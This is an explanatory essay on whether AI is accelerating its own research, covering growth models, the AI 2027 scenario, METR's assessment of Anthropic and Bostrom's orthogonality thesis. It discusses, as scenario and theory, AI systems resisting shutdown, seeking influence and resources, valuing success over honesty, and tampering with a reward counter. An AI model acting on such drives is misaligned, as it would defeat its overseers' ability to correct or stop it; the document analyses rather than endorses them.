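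The actual figure appeared to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 16 points less than Opus 4.8, and studies from that time did not establish that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, one extra point leads to a further gain of a little under 0.6 of a point, which leads to another of about a third of a point, and so on, for a total of slightly more than two points. The feedback would roughly double the effect of adding staff and chips, but progress would still slow if companies stopped adding them.

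Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure, which the staff estimated for themselves, is very likely too high. When engineers work faster, research speeds up by a smaller amount, because it needs computing power as well as labour. Both points suggest that the loop is weaker than 9 per cent implies.

However, the average would not show a recent change. If AI had made staff only 1.2 times as productive over the first eight of those 16 points, the rest of the gain would have come over the last eight, at roughly the threshold rate. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the response is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

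The threshold depends on r, and they had several estimates of software progress from which to calculate r. The table keeps their assumption that research effort triples every year and varies only the growth of software efficiency.

| Estimate of software progress | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied r | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
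| Ho and colleagues (2024), initial training | 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025), all stages | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| Ho (2026), all stages | 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the last estimate, a gain of 9 per cent a point would already be enough, so the finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining depends on the slower estimates of software progress. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower r and raise the threshold again.

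### Money, spurts and narrow progress

Better AI also brings in money, which pays for more chips and data. In the fuller model of Cunningham and colleagues, progress can sustain itself if the software loop and these economic loops add up to more than 1, even if each is below 1 alone. Using the 9 per cent figure, the software loop contributes a little under 0.6. By their formula, purchases of training compute would make up the rest if each index point raised a company's budget by about 7 per cent. They did not estimate the actual rise, and much of the money comes from investors, whose expectations may change without any change in AI. The economic loops are also slower, because companies have to build data centres and obtain chips.

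Progress might accelerate only briefly. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies within software too, since the parts of training that AI cannot improve limit the gain from improving the rest. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. If the code that controls a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the chip's output. Cunningham and colleagues call these short accelerations "growth spurts".

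METR found a possible example when it tested AI agents on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement in speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. These results came from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about research at a large company, but they fit the usual pattern in which researchers find the easy improvements first.

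AI might also improve quickly only at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and parts of mathematics. That could be enough to keep the software loop going, because many improvements to AI software are easy to test. The same systems might improve much more slowly at running a business or judging which research is worth doing. An explosion in software efficiency could then happen without producing a superintelligence.

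### What the equation leaves out

A measures how efficiently a system can do something, and the equation has no term for the system's intelligence. A millionfold gain in efficiency could mean a million times as many researchers of the same ability, or fewer and much better ones. The capabilities index does not show which, because nobody knows how many points separate the best human mind from one that greatly exceeds it. Thorstad's objection to inferring intelligence from transistor counts applies here too. The equation also has no term for goals, so it does not distinguish systems that care about one subject from systems that care about many.

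The model also cannot show where growth stops. With constant exponents and r above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date, although Hutter noted in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in this strict sense. A modeller has to add a ceiling or make r fall as software improves, and past data contain little information about either. Davidson and Houlden guessed that software could improve by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ after AI took over the research.

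With r = 1.2, β = 1 and a first doubling of six months, efficiency would reach the lower of these ceilings after about 3.6 years. It would reach the higher one, which is ten billion times the lower, less than three months later. If training and testing made every doubling take at least a month, the gap would be nearly three years.

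## AI 2027 and the record of AI research done by AI

The growth model gives a condition for an intelligence explosion but no date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) dates every stage. The scenario, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research and builds a superintelligence by December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. They and three co-authors drew on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and invited readers to check the scenario against events.

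### From automated coding to superintelligence

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain trains its models mainly to speed up AI research, and each model helps to build the next. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander summarizes how AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding in 2027 to set off an intelligence explosion.

| Date in the scenario | Stage | Speed of algorithmic progress (without AI = 1) |
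|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps programmers | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 |
| August–September 2027 | Agent-4 is a superhuman AI researcher | 50 |

A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster, and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for all the mental work of AI research, including "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run. In the scenario, an AI vastly better than any human at AI research arrives in November, and one much better than the best human at every cognitive task arrives in December.

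The last column of the table shows what AI 2027 calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take, but it covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates supply about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more compute, which keeps growing at its usual speed, so the multiplier of 10 in June speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

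A high multiplier also uses up the available ideas sooner. If human researchers would run into hard limits after five to ten years, machines with a multiplier of 100 would reach them after 18 to 37 days. *AI 2027* therefore predicts a burst of progress that levels off. According to Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, the multiplier reaches about 2,500 by the end of the story, or nearly seven years of progress a day.

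AI 2027 allows for the compute bottleneck. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders sped up thirtyfold, yet research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about fifty times human speed, and research goes fifty times as fast. These multipliers are judgements, and they are hard to check because Whitfill and Wu's results conflict.

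AI 2027 dates each stage after March 2027 by estimating how long people would take to reach it without AI, then shortening that time to account for AI's help. It puts about three months between the superhuman researcher and the vastly superhuman one. At a research speedup of 50 times, those three months would contain about twelve years of ordinary software research, so a modest error in the speedup would move the later dates a long way.

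AI 2027 also guesses at what Agent-4 would want. In the story, Agent-4 likes succeeding at tasks and pushing AI research forward, and it treats everything else as an annoying constraint, because its training rewarded success more reliably than honesty. This comes close to a mind devoted to one subject, but AI 2027 describes a mixture of drives, including gaining influence and avoiding shutdown, and presents all of it as speculation.

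### The most likely year and the middle estimate

AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, because the effects of AI on AI research then begin to compound. It says the events of 2027 might plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The two can differ because a forecaster might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less, and still think the event will probably come after 2027. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that a detailed story is always less likely to come true than a vague one.

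The AI 2027 forecasters have since moved their forecasts later and then earlier again. They have also changed the milestone from a "superhuman coder" to an "automated coder", which is a slightly lower bar. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
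| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Somewhat later than 2027 | 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

### How the authors graded themselves

Early in 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on measurable items had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent rather than the predicted 85. The group also judged that AI was speeding up research less than predicted, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate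 of how much AI was helping at the start.

In the scenario, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would arrive after 49 months, around the middle of 2029. The authors expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it by about another year.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70 and 90 per cent of the pace in AI 2027. The scenario's clearest errors were about politics and public opinion. China had apparently not merged its companies' AI research into a national effort, and the authors' chosen survey showed no rise in public attention to AI.

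The grade depends on the method of averaging. In the first round, the averages by category were between 58 and 66 per cent. The fifteen individual predictions had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but seven of them were about compute. A more serious limitation is that all the predictions graded so far come from the part of the story that extends existing trends. Revenue and test scores could stay on schedule for two years even if research never sped up fiftyfold in the third year.

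### METR's time horizon

The authors had relied heavily on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. The model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and the horizon is the point where a curve fitted to the results crosses 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

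The time horizon METR measured rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. *AI 2027* calculated that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 models would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person years.

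In the spring of 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours, because METR has too few tasks longer than that. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the results show little of how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and one or two more failures can change the estimate by many hours. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable. The measure therefore stopped giving usable estimates for the strongest models just when evidence of an acceleration would have mattered most.

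The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether it would be finite. Kokotajlo had required an 80 per cent time horizon of three years for an automated coder. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him, which was one reason his median forecast moved earlier.

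By August the authors preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Their simplest version assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo started from an uplift of 2, assumed a doubling time of five months, and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

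The date depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo took a lower bound of 1.04 from a METR study that found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its selection of participants had biased those figures downwards. Starting from 1.04, with the same doubling time, the uplift would not reach 20 until spring 2030.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reported in June 2026, in "When AI builds itself", that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* connects this figure with the possibility that AI will soon improve itself without human supervision. But coding is only part of AI research, and even in *AI 2027*, machines that do all the coding raise the multiplier only to 4.

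Anthropic's broader measure is an index that sorts its research and development work by level of automation. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and their ratings of what counts as leading may differ from an engineer's. The index also doesn't measure how much Claude's work speeds up research. If Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

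On 6 September, OpenAI announced in a post called "Research acceleration" that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

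Kirgis and colleagues tested agents' independence more directly in "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?", from July 2026. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

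Two cases cannot establish a general failure rate, and a researcher who has spent months on a question may judge a different approach harshly. The result still fits OpenAI's description of its intern. The agents could do work that somebody had specified, but fell short when they had to decide what was worth doing and whether their results were convincing. In AI 2027, research taste is also among the last human skills that machines match.

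Self-reported productivity gains have also been unreliable. In METR's randomised trial with early-2025 tools, experienced open-source programmers took longer on their tasks when allowed to use AI. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weak evidence about 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

### Looking for an acceleration in the models

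If AI were speeding up research substantially, models should be improving faster. Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which left room for a smaller one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

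The technology writer Ramez Naam was sceptical of the evidence in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", published the same month, and pointed out that scores on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks had stayed flat. Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index partly supported his view. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that growth at about 15 points a year, close to the rate since 2024. Even if AI was doing much more of the work of improving AI, the best public models were not yet improving noticeably faster.

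Companies test and use new models before they release them, so public scores lag behind the models in internal use. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined some of Anthropic's non-public data on training, compute, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

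METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

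METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. He also reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

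The index may overstate the improvement because it consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model multiplied their productivity by about twelve. According to Infobae, METR gave these answers very little weight because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

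Outsiders cannot check the most important parts of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that most of the evidence it found most informative had been removed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

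The assessment is still the best evidence so far that AI has sped up AI research at a leading company. METR does not sell AI models, it saw results that Naam could not, and it published reasons to doubt its own number. Researchers told METR that progress came mainly from people using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

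### One step or a rising curve

A company that works twice as fast as before is in an intelligence explosion only if the speed-up is still growing. Its pace could instead double once and stay there.

Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the pace of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. But those models cover only a few months, and Anthropic has removed much of the evidence about what caused their gains.

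Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, treated the speed-up as the start of a curve. They counted 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase in METR's figure of 1.9, or about 0.7, and so took AI to be making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They estimated that this put reality five months ahead of the scenario. The speed-up surprised them, because less than three months earlier the chance of one that large by November had been under 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

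The figure of 1.7 applies to overall progress. If compute supplies half of that progress and grows at its usual rate, algorithms must be improving about 2.4 times as fast as they would without AI. The AI 2027 scenario had a multiplier of 1.9 for the end of 2026.

The update gives a unanimous forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Among the methods used to date the superhuman researcher, a model filtered to match METR's figure gave a median of February 2027. A straight-line projection of research taste gave summer or early autumn 2027, and a projection of employees' own productivity estimates gave mid-2028. The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods start from figures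 about one company.

Small differences in the estimated speed-up from AI in the recent past also change these projections a lot. If the speed-up was 1.2 in May 2026, a value the authors tried, and 1.7 in November, then the part above 1 grew three and a half times in six months. If it kept growing at that rate, the speed-up would be almost ten by November 2027. If the May value was 1.4 instead, the same method gives a speed-up of only about three. Nobody knows the May figure precisely enough to choose between the two values.

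The authors published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. Lifland and colleagues could not settle on an explanation for why their earlier model had been wrong, which is a reason for caution about the new dates as well as the old ones. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

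### Whether an explosion has begun

People disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun partly because they define it differently. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as an AI system designing its successor with no human help. It has not started by that definition, but it has been under way for some time if the term also covers people and machines improving AI together.

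Company leaders generally use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in the looser sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that it "is starting to happen across the industry", in an essay that called for companies to slow down together. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to therandomarchivist's personal newsletter, *2027*. He was describing researchers and models working together on the next models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said a year earlier that deep-learning systems might be less than a decade away from superintelligence. All three help to run companies that gain from a reputation for rapid progress, though Amodei's call to slow down goes against his company's commercial interest.

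More than twenty researchers wrote in a cautious paper of 28 September, reported by the Brazilian magazine Exame, that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Such a system would probably be more independent than anything METR found at Anthropic, but it might still fall well short of a superintelligence.

Paul Christiano, who had long expected any intelligence explosion to begin gradually, now thinks the fast part is close. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he predicted that AI's abilities would improve much faster within a year or two, as AI automates AI research. He wants companies to slow down now. Mowshowitz is less certain of the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat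 under 50 per cent, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year by default.

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the whole forecast in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that larger language models will not be enough. He regards self-improvement as a story futurists have told since the 1960s to avoid the technical details. He is right that "the models will work it out" is not a design, but a company can speed up its research without knowing where it will lead. Newport also wrote before METR published its measurements. Because he does not identify the missing innovations, it is difficult to tell whether faster research is bringing them closer.

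Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made a narrower objection in September, disputing that OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can match people across most mental work. He could be right even if AI research is accelerating, since a model can speed up its developers' work without having general intelligence.

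The longest timelines come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert's date was 2050, and the median date was 2047 among superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting contests. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, since the machine must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel also answered about six months before METR reported on Anthropic, and the institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

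## Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that only calculates pi

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that a superintelligence's only final goal could be to calculate the decimals of pi. By contrast, the growth models in the previous sections have no term for goals, and *AI 2027* gives its fictional Agent-4 a mixture of drives. Few serious works come closer than Bostrom's to the single-subject claim, but he was describing a possibility and did not forecast that anyone would build such a machine.

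### Any intelligence with almost any goal

The "orthogonal" in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis measures intelligence and the other lists final goals, almost every point on the graph stands for a possible mind. Besides the pi calculator, his examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips.

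Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. It does not include good judgement about which ends are worth having. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future pain, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner who might, for example, schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays.

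The thesis gets some support from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact without coming to want anything new. But Bostrom needs only the weaker assumption that a strong enough standing desire could outweigh any motives that a machine's beliefs produced.

The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, defended the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but conceded that it is false if taken literally. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. Neither exclusion rules out the goal of calculating pi, which has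 a short definition.

### Possible and likely

Armstrong's main argument starts with an imaginary designer who has unlimited intelligence and resources. This designer wants as many digits of pi as possible and tries to build an efficient machine, able to exist in our universe, that has the same goal. Anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible must believe that the designer would fail, that no evolutionary pressure or training could ever produce one, and that a human society would fail even with a million years and huge resources. These beliefs are hard to defend, so Armstrong has a good case that the machine is possible.

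His argument shows much less about the machines that people will build, because real designers have particular methods and goals. Armstrong thought the thesis mattered to them mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom noted that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be difficult even for someone who knew how to create one. But he also wrote that a machine that values only the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare, an engineering claim that the orthogonality thesis does not support.

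*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises defenders of the orthogonality thesis for sometimes arguing as though they had shown that an unfriendly AI is likely, when they can easily defend only the claim that one is possible. Treating the pi calculator as a forecast would be the same mistake.

Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, also defines a strong form of the thesis, which claims that a mind with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. He imagines aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of them. This shows that the planning is the same whatever the reason for wanting paperclips. However, these people want money to spend on other things, so the example does not show that a mind with paperclips as its only final goal would be equally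 easy to create.

Bostrom suggests predicting a superintelligence's goals from how it was made. If its designers can control its goals, it will have the ones they choose, so a superintelligence that only calculates pi requires designers who want one. A superintelligence made by copying a human brain may inherit that person's goals. A copy of a devoted number theorist might stay devoted to number theory, but it would probably also keep the theorist's political views and concern for family and friends.

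### What a pi calculator would need to know

People may predict some of a machine's instrumental goals without knowing its final goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means help with a very wide range of ends, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five such means, and the table applies them to the goal of calculating pi.

| Instrumental goal | How it would help with calculating pi | Knowledge it would require |
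|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | A machine without power calculates nothing | Security, and the plans of people who might switch it off |
| Keeping the same final goal | With a different goal, it would stop calculating | The workings of its own program |
| Greater intelligence | Better methods produce more digits for the same energy | Mathematics and computer science |
| Better technology | Faster computers produce more digits | Physics, chemistry and engineering |
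| More resources | More computers produce more digits | Mining, energy, trade and space travel |

A superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate pi might learn most of science and still calculate few digits for a long time. If it did not mind waiting, it would have reason to build power stations and computer factories first, because those would let it calculate far more digits later. Bostrom expects a superintelligence without serious rivals to send self-copying probes into space and keep expanding until it could reach no more matter. It could endanger people without disliking them, since they use resources and might interfere with it.

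The machine's need for knowledge is also limited. In the standard models of decision-making, information has no value to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions. A pi calculator would have reason to study human psychology while people could still stop it, but none to study Roman poetry. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. A pi calculator might similarly discard what it no longer needed and spend nearly all its computing power on digits, but only after it had secured everything within reach.

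Rival superintelligences would change these predictions. If a machine started late, others might already have taken the resources it wanted, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how several superintelligences would interact.

### When a maximiser concentrates

Whether a machine with two final goals concentrates on one of them depends on how much each further unit of effort is worth. Suppose a machine values number theory and botany, and has 100 units of effort to divide between them after meeting needs such as energy and security. It puts x units into number theory and y into botany.

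If the total value is 2x + y, a unit of effort is always worth 2 in number theory and 1 in botany. The machine does best by putting all 100 units into number theory, for a total of 200, so it never does any botany even though it values it. Moving 20 units to botany would reduce the total to 180.

If x units of effort on number theory and y units on botany have a total value of 2√x + √y, each further unit in either subject adds less than the one before. The total is highest when a little more effort would add the same amount in either subject. An extra unit adds about 1/√x in number theory and 1/(2√y) in botany, and these are equal when x is four times y. The machine therefore spends 80 of its 100 units on number theory and 20 on botany, for a total value of about 22.4, compared with 20 if it did only number theory.

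When further work on a subject adds less and less value, a superintelligence spreads its effort across subjects, but the share each subject gets can change as resources grow. In the last row of the table, the value of botany is a logarithm, which eventually flattens much more than a square root does.

| Total value | Best split of 100 units (number theory, botany) | Best split of a million units |
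|---|---|---|
| 2x + y | 100, 0 | 1,000,000, 0 |
| 2√x + √y | 80, 20 | 800,000, 200,000 |
| √x + ln(1 + y) | 83, 17 | 998,003, 1,997 |

In the last case, botany's share falls from 17 per cent to 0.2 per cent, although the machine does over a hundred times as much botany as before. A superintelligence with enormous resources could spend nearly all its effort on one subject even if it valued several, with diminishing returns to each. Nobody knows which formula, if any, would describe a real superintelligence. The question doesn't arise in the pi example because the machine has only one final goal.

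A maximiser might not stop even if its goal has an obvious end point. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to check the number, because each check makes success slightly more certain and the machine has no other use for the resources.

People rarely behave like this. The economist Herbert Simon observed that they "satisfice", choosing something good enough and moving on. A satisficing machine whose goal was to calculate a trillion digits of pi would stop once it had them. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, one reader argued that a sensibly designed mind would satisfice and have many complex goals, not reduced to a single score. Another replied that human minds are messy because natural selection shaped them, and that someone who wrote a mind from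 scratch could give it a single measure of success. But developers train today's leading AI systems on human writing instead of writing their minds from scratch, which favours the first reader's view.

### Goertzel's doubt

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel argued about the pi example. Goertzel was an AI researcher trying to build a machine with human-level intelligence, and Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Goertzel thought the orthogonality thesis might be true but did not see why anyone should care what is possible "in principle". He instead proposed an "interdependency thesis", that in practice a mind's level of intelligence strongly affects which final goals it is likely to have.

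In 2025 enthusiasts calculated more than 300 trillion digits of pi with commercially available hardware. Calculating pi does not need a superintelligence, and Goertzel thought this made it a very unlikely goal for one. He expected that a superintelligence built with that goal and connected to the real world would end up pursuing "some different, less idiotic goal".

The interdependency thesis does not contradict Bostrom's, because superintelligent pi calculators could be possible but extremely rare. Goertzel's prediction that a machine would abandon the goal is a stronger claim, and it requires a mechanism to explain why that would happen. Muehlhauser asked why a machine would decide that its final goal was stupid, especially when it had an instrumental reason to keep it. He thought a machine whose final goal was to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers,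 would just be very good at settling it.

Goertzel answered, without supplying a mechanism, that describing a superhuman mind as an optimiser might be like a dog describing its owner as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate up to a point but misses most of what the owner does. The warning is fair, but it also applies to his own forecast, because people who understand so little about such a mind can't be confident that it would find calculating pi idiotic. Goertzel conceded that both sides relied more on intuition than on argument.

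He also noticed that Bostrom claims only that certain instrumental goals are useful for "a wide range" of final goals, not for nearly all of them. The difference matters for predictions about machines in general, but less for the pi calculator, because more computers would help with a calculation that never ends.

One reader of the exchange thought pi was a terrible example of a goal too dull for an intelligent mind, because people already spend their lives on it. They search its digits for patterns, prove theorems about them, and invent faster algorithms and build supercomputers to calculate them. Another reader objected that Goertzel had said nothing about boredom. The first reader is right that pi can occupy an intelligent mind for a lifetime. But the people who study it also have families and hobbies, so they are weak evidence about a mind with no other final goal. They also find pi interesting,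 and Bostrom's machine need not.

A more technical doubt in the same discussion was how designers could define such a goal at all. A program gets information about the world only through its inputs, so its designers have to tie the goal to something it can detect. A sceptical commenter suggested that a paperclip maximiser might put one paperclip in a box of mirrors and satisfy its goal with the reflections. Similarly, a machine rewarded for a high number on a digit counter might alter the counter and never calculate another digit, so it would still have a single aim but no longer concentrate on a subject.

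### Loosemore's contradiction and Pinker's objection

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that machines of this kind are logically incoherent. He began with an imagined superintelligence. Its makers tell it to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. The makers protest that its reasoning has gone wrong, but it carries on.

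Loosemore argued that such a machine would know its reasoning was fallible. Its abstract concepts would be vague, its probabilities would contain errors, and it would have to cut its calculations short for lack of time. Yet in the story it must treat its conclusion as beyond question, an assumption he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expected any machine intelligent enough to be dangerous to notice this contradiction and redesign itself to make decisions by balancing many weak constraints, as he thought brains do. He counted about seven billion human minds that work this way, but no working minds of the rigid, logical type.

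Loosemore's argument has some force against a machine that is trying to do what its makers meant. But a pi calculator could know that its makers wanted something else and not care. *Superintelligence 12* gives this answer for a machine that wants to make people smile. Knowing that it makes mistakes gives the pi calculator a reason to check its digits, but not to change its goal. The argument would work if the makers' approval were part of the machine's final goal, but then calculating pi would not be its only goal.

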